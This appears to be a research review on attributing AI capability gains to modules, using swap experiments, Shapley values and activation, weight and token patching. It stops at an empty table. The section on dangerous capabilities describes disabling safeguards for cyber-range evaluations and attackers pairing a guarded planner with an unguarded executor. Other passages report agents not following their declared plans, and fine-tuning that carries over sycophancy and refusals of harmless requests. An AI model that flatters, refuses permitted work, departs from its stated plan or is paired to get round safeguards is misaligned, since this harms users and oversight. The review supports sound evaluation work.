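Evaluators can compare two models by giving both the same helpers or hints. They can learn more by combining the old and new models in one agent. To do this, they divide the agent into modules, assign each module to one model or the other, and test every combination.

### From sixteen combinations to a division of the gain

A common design has four modules. Planning (P) breaks the task into subtasks, reasoning (R) chooses the next move from the latest observations, action (A) turns that choice into a command, and reflection (F) looks for the cause when something fails. Either the old or the new model can run each module, which gives 2⁴ = 16 combinations. Let v(S) be the success rate when the new model runs the modules in S and the old model runs the rest. Evaluators can then calculate the following quantities for planning,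 and the same ones for any other module.

| Quantity | Calculation |
|---|---|
| Natural (pure) indirect effect | v(P) − v(none) |
| Total indirect effect | v(PRAF) − v(RAF) |
| Natural direct effect | v(RAF) − v(none) |
| Interaction with action, other modules old | v(PA) − v(P) − v(A) + v(none) |
| Shapley value | Weighted average of the gains from upgrading planning, over all eight settings of the other modules |

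The Shapley value gives a weight of 1/4 to upgrading planning first, 1/4 to upgrading it last, and 1/12 to each of the six cases in between.

This design splits the cause (the change from old model to new) rather than the score, much as a nicotine-free cigarette separates nicotine from the rest of smoking. The evaluator only has to choose which model receives each module's prompt. But a module doesn't isolate a sub-skill. As with swapped plans, using the new model as the planner brings in its knowledge as well as its planning ability.

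### A planner and an executor

*PEAR* (Dong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested an agent made up of a planner and an executor on 84 everyday tasks in banking, travel, office work and the messaging service Slack. The planner gives subtasks to the executor, which uses the tools and reports back, and the planner can then revise the plan. For three pairs of models, the paper reports results for all four combinations of planner and executor.

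| Old model → new model | Old in both roles | New planner only | New executor only | New in both roles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash → 2.5 Flash | 29.6% | 40.8% | 33.8% | 64.4% |
| GPT-5-nano → GPT-5-mini | 57.7% | 71.8% | 48.7% | 70.2% |
| DeepSeek V3 → R1 | 76.2% | 75.0% | 78.1% | 79.0% |

For Gemini, the new planner alone adds 11 points and the new executor alone adds 4. The other 19 points of the 35-point gain appear only when both are new. The standard error of this interaction is at most about 8 points, so the interaction is probably real. The Shapley values, 21 points for the planner and 14 for the executor, don't show that more than half of the gain requires both.

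The results are quite different for the GPT pair, which differs in size and not in generation. The planner's Shapley value is 18 points. The executor's is −5, because GPT-5-mini was a worse executor than GPT-5-nano when GPT-5-nano did the planning. The DeepSeek gain is too small to divide between planner and executor.

Dong and colleagues conclude that a weak planner reduces performance more than a weak executor does. The GPT results support this, as do the Gemini results, though less strongly. With Gemini, switching the executor back to the old model lowers the score by 24 points, and switching the planner back lowers it by 31.

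Much of what the planner contributes is keeping track of progress, which earlier sections called context handling, rather than planning. In a separate test with more rounds of work, Gemini 2.5 Flash filled both roles and succeeded on 60% of tasks when both agents had a record of earlier steps, 28% when neither did, and 62% when only the planner did.

### CapaBench and ShapleyFlow

In *Who's the MVP?*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025) ran the full four-module design on their benchmark, CapaBench, which has more than 1,500 tasks in seven domains. Llama-3-8B, a small open-weight model, served as the old model, and each of nine other models served in turn as the new one. The method's 2026 successor, ShapleyFlow, explicitly treats the component upgrades as the players in Shapley's game. A missing player is then a module that still runs on the old model, so every combination of upgrades is a working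 agent.

The table gives the results for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, with the Shapley values in percentage points.

| Domain | Llama-3-8B | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Planning | Reasoning | Action | Reflection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online shopping | 26.3% | 32.4% | −0.4 | 1.9 | 5.6 | −0.9 |
| Navigation planning | 58.7% | 71.9% | 0.0 | 3.0 | 10.6 | −0.6 |
| Ticket ordering | 19.9% | 62.9% | 0.3 | 18.6 | 21.7 | 2.4 |
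| Maths | 18.0% | 83.4% | 3.8 | 13.1 | 44.2 | 4.2 |
| Theorem proving | 5.5% | 85.3% | 1.2 | 5.7 | 66.0 | 6.9 |
| Robot cooperation | 8.9% | 92.6% | 11.4 | 38.8 | 31.9 | 1.7 |
| Operating system | 1.0% | 60.8% | 7.8 | 45.8 | 7.1 | −0.8 |

Action accounts for 83% of the gain in theorem proving, while reasoning accounts for 77% of the gain in the operating system tasks, where an agent types commands into a terminal. Yang and colleagues explain that these agents discover most of what they need along the way, and that the commands are familiar and easy to write. A single figure for "the contribution of reasoning" would hide this variation, and the contribution may well vary as much from one cyber task to another.

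The planning module contributes little in every domain, even in navigation planning, but it only makes the first breakdown into subtasks. Every later decision about what to do next counts as reasoning. In theorem proving, the action module presumably writes the proof itself, which is hardly "execution" in the ordinary sense. Each module's share therefore depends heavily on where the designers drew the boundaries.

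A stronger model can also perform worse as a component. In ticket ordering, the larger Llama 70B scored 1.6%, against 19.9% for Llama-3-8B, and its action module had a Shapley value of −27.5 points. The same model gained 39 points in maths. A drop this large in ticket ordering probably reflects a poor fit with the agent's software more than a lack of skill.

#### Did the attributions predict the best configuration?

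Yang and colleagues used the Shapley values to assemble agents from the modules of different models. In four domains, the assembled agent beat every single model, by 1.5 to 5.8 points. In robot cooperation and operating system tasks it only equalled Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and in maths it scored 83.8%, below the 86.6% that Qwen2.5-32B achieved alone. These scores support a weaker claim than the paper's conclusion that high-value modules consistently improve performance when combined. Each Shapley value describes how well a module works alongside Llama-3-8B and other modules run by its own model, so it doesn't necessarily predict how the module will work alongside a third model.

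As another test, Yang and colleagues changed the baseline in the robot tasks from Llama-3-8B to GPT-3.5 Turbo and checked how often pairs of models stayed in the same order.

| Module | Pairs of models in the same order |
|---|---|
| Reasoning | 92% |
| Action | 86% |
| Planning | 72% |
| Reflection | 58% |

Chance alone would give 50%, so the reflection rankings are barely stable. When an evaluator explains an upgrade, the baseline is always the old model. But the result suggests that one upgrade's shares may not apply to the next, which starts from a stronger model.

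### Leaving one component out

Leave-one-out testing takes fewer runs than testing every combination of components. The evaluator starts with the complete system, changes one component at a time and records the difference in score. For an upgrade, this means starting with the new model and reverting one module at a time to its old version, which gives each module's total indirect effect.

Lu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Agents that Matter*, compared this leave-one-out shortcut with Shapley values on four benchmarks, using teams of four to six AI agents. The rank correlation between the two methods was 0.66 to 0.82, depending on how the researchers intervened on the agents, and leave-one-out used 2.2 to 11.9 times fewer tokens. *Agent That Matters*, a 2026 workshop paper, reports similar agreement for MetaGPT, a system in which language models take the roles of a software company. In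 that system, the Product Manager was close to indispensable, while the QA Engineer contributed nothing or did slight harm.

A method can rank components correctly and still be badly wrong about how much each contributes. For the Gemini pair in *PEAR*, leave-one-out attributes 31 points to the planner and 24 to the executor. The total is 54 points, although the actual gain is 35, because leave-one-out counts the interaction between the two components twice.

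The agreement on rankings is also partly due to easy cases. When an agent team can't run without its coordinator, every method that removes agents ranks the coordinator first. After Lu and colleagues recalculated the Shapley values with the indispensable agent always present, the correlation for the remaining agents fell by 0.11 on average. An upgrade replaces a component's model rather than removing the component, and replacement gave the lowest correlation of the interventions tested, 0.66. In teams with a coordinator, replacement also spread the credit much more evenly than removal did.

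Leave-one-out fails when components can substitute for each other. In one office-work benchmark where two agents had the same role, leave-one-out scores had a correlation of only 0.10 to 0.50 with Shapley values. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) goes further and gives every agent an identical clone. Removing any one agent then changes nothing, so every agent gets zero credit under leave-one-out.

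The improvements in an upgrade could easily be redundant. Suppose the new planner avoids dead ends and the new reflection module recovers from them. Either one alone raises success from 20% to 60%, and so do both together. Leave-one-out assigns zero to each module and leaves the 40-point gain unexplained, while the Shapley value assigns 20 points to each.

A good compromise is to upgrade each module alone in the old agent, then revert each module alone in the new agent. Together with the all-old and all-new agents, this takes 10 combinations for four modules and 22 for ten. If modules interact only in pairs, the average of the gain from upgrading a module and the loss from reverting it is its Shapley value. If these averages don't add up to the total gain, three or more modules must be interacting, and the evaluator needs to test more combinations.

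Asking a language model to predict the results of the missing combinations doesn't work, although it takes even fewer resources. In a Minecraft-based planning test, the model's predictions disagreed with the outcome in 30–52% of cases, mostly because it predicted success where the system failed. Lu and colleagues found that using a stronger model as the judge was no more reliable.

They also show that the intervention should match the decision it informs. To choose the one agent whose prompt most needed improving, they used leave-one-out to rank agents by the effect of a better prompt, which led to 48.0% success. Ranking agents by the effect of removing them led to 44.2%. Evaluators who want to explain an upgrade should therefore swap models, even where removing a module is easier.

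### When one model takes over another's work

The swap design assumes that a model handles another model's plan as it would its own, but a model may not follow even its own plan. Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, had three open-weight models each write a plan and then work step by step with the plan in view. A run counted as faithful if the model carried out every checkable step in the declared order, even if it took other actions in between.

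On three of the four benchmarks, only 12–45% of runs were faithful, depending on the model. Runs with longer plans were faithful less often. On a web-browsing benchmark, DeepSeek-V4 followed 39% of plans with four or five steps and 10% of those with eight to ten. These figures are rough because the automatic check agreed only modestly with human annotators, though about as well as the annotators agreed with each other.

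Departing from a plan can be sensible when the environment turns out differently than expected. But if the executor mostly ignores the plan, swapping plans changes little, and planning gets almost no credit even if the new model plans much better.

The software connecting the modules matters too. Oota and colleagues also built executors that enforce the structure of a plan, for instance by handing out each subgoal in turn. On simulated household tasks, DeepSeek-V4 succeeded 48% of the time with a plan it was free to ignore and 84% of the time with an enforced hierarchical plan. The kind of plan also changed, so enforcement may not explain the whole difference. Still, changing the software raised the same model's success rate by 36 points, as much as the whole Gemini gain in *PEAR*.

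The study gives one reason to swap plans instead of grading them. An AI judge's ratings of plan quality hardly correlated with success on the same tasks (at most 0.18). Many plans scored near the top of the scale, which left little variation to correlate with success. Even so, an evaluator who used such ratings as a mediator would find almost no indirect effect.

#### What crosses the boundary

Ganz, Nacson and colleagues (2026), in *The Handoff Tax*, switched between a weaker and a stronger model partway through software engineering tasks. The second model inherited the edited files and either the full record of the first model's work or no record. The table shows how much of the gap between the two models' pass rates the combination recovered, where 0% is the weaker model alone and 100% is the stronger model alone.

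| First model → second model | Full record | Files only |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 → Opus 4.7 | 47% | 64% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna → Sol | 36% | 84% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 → Haiku 4.5 | 50% | 28% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol → Luna | 79% | 53% |

The stronger model did worse when given the weaker model's record, while the weaker model benefited from the stronger one's. For Claude, discarding the weaker model's work and letting Opus 4.7 start again was even cheaper and more accurate than having it continue. Sol's measured contribution in the later part of a task would be 36% or 84% of the gap, depending on what Luna passed on. A mixed cell in a swap experiment therefore has no single correct value until the evaluator specifies what the first model passes to the second.

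Some models also react to unfamiliar material in general. In *Evaluating Performance Drift from Model Switching in Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, Khraishi, Zafar and colleagues (2026) had each of nine models write the last turn of conversations begun by the others. On a test of following instructions, success changed by between −8 and +13 points compared with the same model finishing its own conversation. Gemini 2.5 Flash did better after any other model's turns than after its own, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 did slightly worse. Two numbers per model, one for its influence on the model that follows and one for its sensitivity to the model before it, explained about 70% of the variation.

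Swaps may cause less disruption when the old and new models belong to the same family. Khraishi and colleagues found almost no effect when one GPT-5 model took over from another in answering questions about a text, and *Reasoning Relay* (2025) reports that a model can often continue a partial chain of reasoning from a stronger model in its family. But sharing a family doesn't remove the problem, since the models in each of Ganz and colleagues' two pairs also came from the same family.

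An upgrade may change how well a model uses another model's work. *Off-Trajectory Reasoning* (2025) tested whether 15 open-weight models could recover from misleading reasoning inserted into their own and build on correct but incomplete reasoning, and concluded that optimising models for benchmarks neglects these abilities. If the new model is better at using another model's work, a swap experiment would attribute the improvement to execution, although it might not help a model that works alone. Evaluators can check for this by giving both models plans from a third model and, as a baseline, replaying each model's own plans.

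### From a modular agent to one continuous run

The strongest models usually plan, act and correct themselves in a single stream of work, so evaluators have no boundary at which to swap one model for another. They can build a modular agent for the experiment, but they need to check that it reproduces the gain they want to explain, which it may not. In *PEAR*, GPT-5 in both roles scored 68%, slightly below the smaller GPT-5-mini at 70%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored the same as Gemini 2.5 Flash. If an upgrade adds 40 points in a continuous run but 10 in the modular agent, dividing the 10 points among the components explains little about the other 30.

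Claude Opus 4.8 passed a check of this kind in *TasteVal*, where it did about as well when it only designed the experiments as when it also wrote the code. The similar scores make it more plausible that the division between design and coding carries over to continuous runs, but they don't prove it, because in a continuous run a model can revise its plan and code together when coding exposes a flaw in the plan.

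Evaluators can avoid artificial modules by switching models partway through a task, as Ganz and colleagues did. The old model works up to a chosen point, and the new model continues from the files it left. Repeating this at several points and in both directions lets evaluators divide the gain among phases of the task. This would suit a cyber range, where the phases correspond to stages of the attack, though a phase, like a module, is not a pure sub-skill.

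### Applying the design to dangerous capabilities

For a suite of cyber tasks, evaluators could sensibly start with a planner, an executor and a module that diagnoses failures, because each produces text that they can pass to another component. Disabling both models' safeguards is especially important here because the planner receives the whole harmful goal, while the executor may receive only fragments that look harmless. With safeguards on, a difference in refusals would look like a difference in planning.

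The effect of a swap depends on both the module replaced and the outcome measured. In Lu and colleagues' study of a team of medical agents, replacing the model behind the Specialist slightly reduced diagnostic accuracy but improved the ethics score more than any other replacement.

Precision is a bigger obstacle than cost. Ten runs of each of 16 combinations would cost roughly $27,000 to $69,000 at the two Astra models' median prices on Zero Energy. With success rates near 50%, the standard error would be about 9 percentage points for each module's Shapley value and about 32 points for the interaction between two modules with the others fixed. A hundred runs per combination would reduce these errors to about 3 and 10 points but cost ten times as much, so it would be better to look for interactions on cheaper tasks.

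The jump from no successes with GPT-5.6 Sol to eleven out of eleven with GPT-6 Astra would test the method's limits. If only the agent with all four modules upgraded solved the range, each module would get a Shapley value of 25 points, whatever the tasks demanded. Success by only that agent would mean all four upgrades were necessary, but the equal shares alone wouldn't show this. Counting partial progress would reveal more, such as how far an agent gets with only its planner upgraded.

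The mixed combinations also matter in themselves, because an attacker can build them. An attacker might plan with a well-guarded new model and execute with an older open-weight model that has no safeguards. The rate v(P) estimates how dangerous that pairing would be if the planner's safeguards failed to stop it. In *PEAR*, GPT-5 planning for the much smaller GPT-5-nano scored highest of all the GPT pairings, though the margin was well within the noise.

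## Patching internal activations within and between models

The experiments described so far change a model's input or which model does each job. Researchers who have a model's weights, the numbers fixed in training, can also intervene in its internal calculations. A language model processes text in layers. Each layer contains attention heads, which carry information from earlier words to later ones, and a block of neurons, which transforms that information. The values that heads and neurons produce on a particular text are their activations. In activation patching, a researcher copies activations from one run into another and measures how the output changes. The mediator is the head, neuron or group of them whose activations are copied.

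### Mediation inside one network

Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, used this method to study gender bias in GPT-2, a 2019 model from OpenAI. After "The nurse said that", GPT-2 gave "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, a ratio of 0.14. After "The man said that", the ratio was 13.1. They defined the total effect of changing the word as the proportional increase, 13.1 / 0.14 − 1, or about 93. The procedure for one neuron is:

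1. Run the model on the "nurse" sentence, and record the ratio and the neuron's activation.
2. Do the same for the "man" sentence.
3. Run the "nurse" sentence again, but overwrite the neuron's activation with its value from the "man" run. The proportional change in the ratio is the natural indirect effect.
4. Run the "man" sentence with the neuron held at its "nurse" value. The proportional change from the original "nurse" ratio is the natural direct effect.
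5. Average the effects over many sentences, and repeat for other neurons or heads.

The two middle rows below use invented results for steps 3 and 4.

| Sentence | Neuron's value from | Ratio of "he" to "she" | Effect | Share of total on a log scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse | Nurse | 0.14 | – | – |
| Nurse | Man | 0.70 | 4 | 35% |
| Man | Nurse | 2.6 | 18 | 64% |
| Man | Man | 13.1 | 93 | 100% |

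The neuron carries 4% of the effect on the ratio but 35% on the log scale. On the ratio scale, most of the total effect is an interaction, which almost disappears after taking logs. In the real data, the direct and indirect effects added up to roughly the total effect. The effects were also concentrated. In a related test with the small version of GPT-2, patching 10 of the 144 attention heads had as much effect as patching all of them.

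Researchers today usually report only the result of step 3, as a share of the gap between the two original runs. *Test, then Route* (2026) gives a typical formula:

R = (LD_patched − LD_base) / (LD_donor − LD_base)

LD is the difference between the model's raw scores (logits) for two possible answers, which equals the log of the ratio of their probabilities. In the example, R is therefore 35%. The paper counts a patch as changing the answer only if the two answers together keep at least 30% of the probability, because a patch that disrupts the output can otherwise look like a change of answer. In real models too, *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) found that measuring probabilities instead of logit differences changed which words in a sentence appeared most important.

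Explaining an upgrade requires comparing two models on the same prompt instead of one model on two prompts. *What Changed?* (2022) ran the analysis separately on GPT-2 and on versions trained to be less biased, and found that the most influential attention heads were in different layers. Separate analyses don't show how much of the difference between the models each head caused.

### Patching a new model's activations into an old one

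*Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (Prakash, Shaham and colleagues, 2024) introduced cross-model activation patching, which gives both models the same text and copies activations from one into the other. Copying a component's activations from the new model into the old one measures the upgrade's natural indirect effect through that component. The component needs a counterpart in the old model, so the two models normally have to share an architecture.

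Their task lists the contents of seven boxes and then asks what one of them contains. Llama-7B answered correctly 66% of the time. Goat-7B and FLoat-7B, two versions of Llama-7B fine-tuned on arithmetic, scored 82%. In Llama-7B, the researchers found 72 attention heads, in four groups, that could reproduce its full accuracy without the other heads. One group, the Value Fetchers, retrieves the object in the right box. Copying only this group's activations from either fine-tuned model into Llama-7B raised it to that model's accuracy. Copying the activations of the Position Transmitters, which pass on the location of the right object, also recovered a substantial part of the gain.

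The two shares add up to more than 100% because the position information reaches the answer through the Value Fetchers. Asiaee (2026), in *Specialist Mediators*, explains this double counting with a chain in which one component feeds a second, which feeds the output. Patching either component alone recovers the same change as patching both.

The Value Fetchers are also the last step, and their output already contains the answer. Copying that output would recover most of the gain no matter where in the network the improvement began, just as a swapped plan can already contain the solution. Prakash and colleagues suggest that improvements elsewhere in the network contributed to these heads' better output.

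#### What the recovered gain consists of

Asiaee applied the method to Pythia-410M, a small open model, after fine-tuning it separately on three sets of questions. He measured how much probability the model gave to the reference answer, then looked for the components responsible for the increase after fine-tuning.

| Questions | Gain recovered by the top 5 of 408 components | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
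|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school maths) | 34% | 2.0% | 3.5% |
| MMLU (57 subjects) | 93% | 22.7% | 23.9% |
| PubMedQA (biomedical research) | 103% | 40.4% | 54.1% |

Five components carried nearly all of the gain in answer likelihood on MMLU, but the fine-tuned model still did no better than guessing among four options. About 89% of that gain came from the marker that ends an answer, so the model had mostly learned to stop after giving a letter. On PubMedQA, it had learned to answer "yes" to 99.7% of questions. Asiaee acknowledges this and describes the results as changes in answer likelihood. An evaluator who uses likelihood to measure the effect of patching, because it is smoother than a pass rate, could easily explain a change in format instead of a rise in capability.

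### Exchanging weights instead of activations

An activation can be important because a component passes on or amplifies something computed earlier. To find where training stored a change, *Weight Patching* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) copies a component's weights from the fine-tuned model into the base model, which then computes its own activations with them. For instruction following, the analysis suggests that early layers are the likely source, heads in middle layers gather and route the information, and later layers turn it into text. Activation patching alone could credit the gain to any of these stages.

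In *Transferring an analysis of human brain organization to language models*, Lee, Yu and colleagues (2026) compared six base models with versions trained to reason. For each pair, they found the span of neighbouring layers whose relation to the rest of the network had changed most. They then copied the weights of that span into a third model, which descended from the same base but was trained to follow instructions. On three maths tests, accuracy rose by an average of 3.2, 4.2 and 5.1 percentage points. Copying equally wide spans that didn't overlap the chosen one lowered accuracy on average.

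The graft hardly changed factual recall. In five of the six sets, the reasoning-trained model beat the host by 8 to 22 points on TriviaQA, a general-knowledge quiz, but the grafted model stayed closer to the host. This is some of the best evidence that researchers can transfer one part of an upgrade without another, but it doesn't establish that the span contains "reasoning". The grafts also made answers longer, and on one test, forcing the original model to keep writing worked better than the graft in two of the five models tried.

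Other patching experiments distinguish changes in ability from changes in how a model responds. When a model generates text, it uses a cache of keys and values computed for the earlier words. Loos and Eberle (2026), in *KV-Cache Patching*, fine-tuned three models on 12 tasks and gave each base model the fine-tuned version's cache. Habits such as answering in German or refusing harmless requests mostly carried over, and a tendency to flatter largely did too, but abilities such as turning requests into structured data mostly did not. Such a test could help evaluators tell a drop in refusals from a gain in skill. However, the models had at most 8 billion parameters and were only lightly fine-tuned, and the habits depended less on the cache when fine-tuning was stronger.

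A score can also rise because a model starts using information it already had. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, tested whether models could judge the truth of statements such as negated facts. Simple classifiers applied to the models' internal states separated true from false almost perfectly, even in base models that answered poorly. Further training then corrected the answers. An evaluator who only asked the models questions would have recorded a gain in knowledge, even though the information was present before that training.

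### Exchanging single tokens

Researchers can also let the old model write an answer but replace a few of its tokens with the new model's. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, did this with Qwen3-4B-Base and a version of it trained by reinforcement learning (RL), which rewards correct answers. They compared the two models' top-ranked next tokens at each position. The base model generated the token where these agreed, and the RL model generated it where they differed, which was at about 4% of positions. They tested this on 120 problems from AIME, a US maths competition.

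| Intervention on the base model | Success rate per attempt | Share of the RL gain |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.0% | 0% |
| Start with "Alright" | 13.2% | 35% |
| Start with "Alright", then use the base model's own first choice where the models differ | 14.7% | 51% |
| Use the RL model's choice where the models differ | 18.4% | 90.5% |
| RL model alone | 19.3% | 100% |

A single opening word recovers a third of the gain, and that third is hard to describe as a new skill. But the 4% figure can make the rest of the change look smaller than it is. The answers averaged 6,217 tokens, so the RL model supplied about 250, enough for a detailed outline of a solution. It also read the whole text before choosing each token. Zhang and colleagues warn that the shares recovered by different interventions may overlap and are not separate causes that add up to the total.

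*Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that replacing 1.0–4.1% of the base model's tokens with the RL model's reproduces the RL model's accuracy exactly. With deterministic generation, this is almost guaranteed, because using the RL model's token wherever the two models differ produces the RL model's own text. The informative findings are how rarely their tokens differ and that random replacements at the same positions don't help. *Sparse but Critical* (2026) adds the reverse experiment, in which putting a small fraction of the base model's tokens into the RL model's answers lowered accuracy to the base model's level or below.

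*Reasoning Can Be Restored by Correcting a Few Decision Tokens* (2026) links decision tokens to planning. Planning-related tokens became 17 times as likely when a reasoning model's choices corrected a base model's reasoning. This suggests that planning accounts for part of the improvement, but words about planning can accompany a better solution without causing it.

#### Steering the old model at selected moments

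In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) tried to separate the choice of what to do next from the ability to do it. They used a sparse autoencoder, a small network that finds recurring patterns in activations, to sort each reasoning model's sentences into 5 to 15 categories, such as checking a result. For each category, they trained a steering vector, which pushes the base model towards that kind of step when added to its activations. The base model then wrote the answer. When the two models disagreed on the next token, the reasoning model's activations determined which vector to add.

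Across nine pairs of models and three maths tests, the steered base models recovered on average about 76% of the gap when the reasoning model was trained with RL, and about 11% when training included imitating worked reasoning, as in models distilled from a stronger one. The contrast is clearest for three reasoning models built from the same base, Qwen2.5-32B. The table gives accuracy on MATH500, a set of competition problems.

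| Reasoning model | Training | Base | Steered base | Reasoning model | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B | RL | 61.1% | 81.8% | 95.8% | 60% |
| R1-Distill-32B | Imitation | 61.0% | 66.4% | 97.5% | 15% |
| QwQ-32B | Imitation, then RL | 60.9% | 66.3% | 98.3% | 14% |

Venhoff and colleagues conclude that RL mainly teaches a model when to use reasoning steps it already has, while imitation teaches new ones. For two of the RL pairs, choosing the category at random cut the recovery from about 77% to between 20% and 28%, so the choice of step matters. But the researchers trained the vectors, and a small network that sets their strength, to predict the reasoning model's next tokens. Some of that model's skill may therefore have come from the vectors as well as the timing. The researchers acknowledge that the low figure for imitation could reflect poorly trained vectors.

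An evaluator could still use the idea to separate the sources of an upgrade's gain. In a hybrid, the new model would choose only the kind of step, and the old model would carry it out. If the hybrid recovers most of the gain, the old model could already carry out those steps, which comes close to attributing the gain to better planning. If it recovers little, the cause remains unclear.

### What would justify calling a component "planning"

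Finding the heads that carry a gain doesn't show which sub-skill they belong to. To name their groups of heads, Prakash and colleagues changed one feature of the text at a time. If a head carries an object's position, copying its activation from a text with a different position should make the model name the object in that new place. If it carries the object itself, the model should name the other text's object. The Value Fetchers and two other groups passed such tests. The fourth group responded to none of them, so the researchers named it "Structure Reader" based on the words its heads attend to, which is much weaker evidence.

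Sets of components that reproduce a behaviour often include some that serve other functions. In *Skill Path*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) try to isolate a skill by breaking the network into a graph, pruning it, and then using interventions and counterfactuals to remove effects that don't belong to the skill, which leaves a linear chain of components. They applied the method to three skills: attending to the previous token, continuing a repeated pattern, and learning from examples in the prompt. All three are far simpler than revising a long plan after a failed step.

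The same internal direction can also have different effects in different places. Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, consider a small push v along a direction that supposedly represents a concept. The change in the probability of words expressing the concept is approximately:

change ≈ σ(Jv) × σ(r) × Corr(r, Jv)

Jv is the push's effect on the logits, and r marks the words that express the concept. The standard deviations and the correlation weight each word by its current probability. The first factor, capacity, measures whether the push affects the output at all. The second, responsiveness, is large when the concept's words are neither very unlikely nor almost certain. The third, alignment, measures whether the push favours those words over others.

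If the concept's words have a total probability of q, responsiveness is √(q(1 − q)). It is 0.5 when q is 50%, 0.1 when q is 1% and 0.01 when q is 0.01%. A push that strongly promotes planning in a new model may therefore do almost nothing in an old one that gives planning words a low probability, even if the direction represents the same concept in both. In tests on four models and 50 concepts, low capacity reduced the effect by 84% and low responsiveness reduced it by 95%. When alignment was low, the push could even suppress the concept it was supposed to promote.

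A direction shared by two models can also affect them differently. *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (2025) took a direction from a base model's activations and added it to a reasoning model, which began to backtrack, or reconsider earlier steps. Adding the direction to the base model did not produce backtracking. A label that describes what a component does in the new model may therefore be wrong for its counterpart in the old one.

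To justify calling a set of activations "planning", evaluators could use tasks with two workable routes. They would take two runs with the same facts available, each about to follow a different route, and copy the activations from one into the other. If the activations carry the plan, the second run should switch routes without carrying out the steps any worse or losing knowledge of the task. Disabling the same activations should harm a model's choice of steps much more than its ability to follow a supplied plan. Both results would have to hold on new tasks and in both models. Even then, "planning" would only mean the choice of route, and recovering from failures would need its own test.

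### Whether the explanation is unique

In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue that many studies of model internals claim more than their evidence supports. They use Pearl's ladder of causation, which separates three kinds of claim: that two things go together, that changing one changes the other on average, and that a particular case would have turned out differently if one of them had been changed. In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers, about half could be read as stronger than the method allowed. They attribute this more to unsettled vocabulary than to unreliable findings.

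Patching a component shows that it is sufficient to change the output, but not that it is necessary or the only sufficient component, because another path might produce the same behaviour. Two evaluators could correctly identify different sets of heads that each recover 90% of a gain. Patching in the other direction, from the old model into the new one, partially tests whether a component is necessary.

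A more basic problem, which also affects the leaderboard data, is identifying the variables themselves. If two internal quantities, P and K, represent planning and knowledge, then P + K and P − K contain exactly the same information, so a method that only has to reproduce the activations can't determine which pair the network uses. Identifying P and K requires cases in which one changes without the other, and an upgrade that improves both provides few of these.

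Supporters of a pragmatic approach, including Neel Nanda and colleagues, reply that researchers should judge an explanation by whether it helps with a well-chosen practical task. Joshi and colleagues answer that success on one task is evidence about other tasks only if it rules out explanations that would fail on them. They cite classifiers of internal states that stopped working on new data. Both positions are reasonable for different purposes. A developer who wants to detect one behaviour in one model can test a classifier directly, but an evaluator who attributes 60% of a gain to planning is making a claim about what planning is, which a classifier's usefulness doesn't support.

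Part of the critique applies less to neural networks than to people. Joshi and colleagues consider most claims about individual cases unverifiable, but Vig and colleagues had pointed out that researchers can rerun the same text with any activation changed. Researchers can therefore observe what would have happened if a head had produced a different value. They can't directly observe what would have happened if the model had planned better, because they would need to know which values amount to better planning.

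#### States that never occur naturally

A patched network, which Asiaee calls a chimera, runs one model's weights on another's activations and may enter a state that neither model would reach by itself. Asiaee's patched PubMedQA model scored slightly better than the fine-tuned model it was copying, which is why the table shows 103%. Patched networks can also break down. When Loos and Eberle had fine-tuned models use the base model's cache throughout a parsing task, 17–41% of the answers collapsed into repetition. Without a check for such failures, a researcher could mistake the collapse for proof that the cache was essential to the skill.

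Evaluators can check whether swapping plans disrupts a model by giving it its own plan back. The same check doesn't work for activations, because copying a model's own activations into an identical run changes nothing. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) uses a better control in a study of arithmetic. It copies activations between two training stages twice, once from a problem with a different carried digit and once from the same problem, then subtracts the second effect from the first to remove the disruption caused by crossing models. The study found no easily isolated "carry" variable introduced by later training, but it tested only 15 pairs of problems.

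The subtraction can't measure the upgrade itself, because copying from the same problem is then the treatment. Evaluators can instead check whether patching breaks tasks the old model already solved. In Lee and colleagues' study, the models kept 92% of their previously correct answers after a graft in the chosen span and 82% after grafts elsewhere. Because the models sample their answers, some of those losses would occur in any rerun, so evaluators need an unpatched rerun as a baseline.

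### Long tasks and closed models

Cross-model patching compares two models on identical text. In an agent's run, the text diverges once the models choose different commands and the target system returns different results. Researchers can force both models to read one recorded run, but they then measure the probability each model assigns to the recorded actions, not whether it would succeed. Switching weights or choosing individual tokens during a live run avoids this problem, but all such experiments described here used tasks much shorter than a 15-hour attack on a cyber range.

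Outside evaluators often can't run these experiments because they lack access to the weights. Laubrock examined the internal states of six open-weight base models and their later versions, and traced the change from stage to stage in the two whose developers had released intermediate checkpoints. But in a pilot with four commercial models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, he could only send prompts and read the answers.

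Token replacement requires less access than other kinds of patching because the evaluator only needs to know each model's preferred next token for a given text. A developer could provide this without releasing weights, but would have to do so for both the old and new models. The other kinds require the developer to run the experiment or give evaluators secure access to both models' weights.

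## Removing a sub-skill by ablation, unlearning or data filtering

Copying part of a new model into an old one tests whether that part can raise the old model's score. Many researchers instead set some of a model's parameters to zero (ablation), train it to lose certain knowledge (unlearning), or leave that knowledge out of its training data (filtering). These methods measure how much a score depends on what was removed, not what made the score rise.

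Suppose an old model solves 20% of a set of tasks, a new one solves 60%, and researchers remove the same knowledge from both. The table gives three hypothetical results.

| What the upgrade improved | Old model | New model | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|---|
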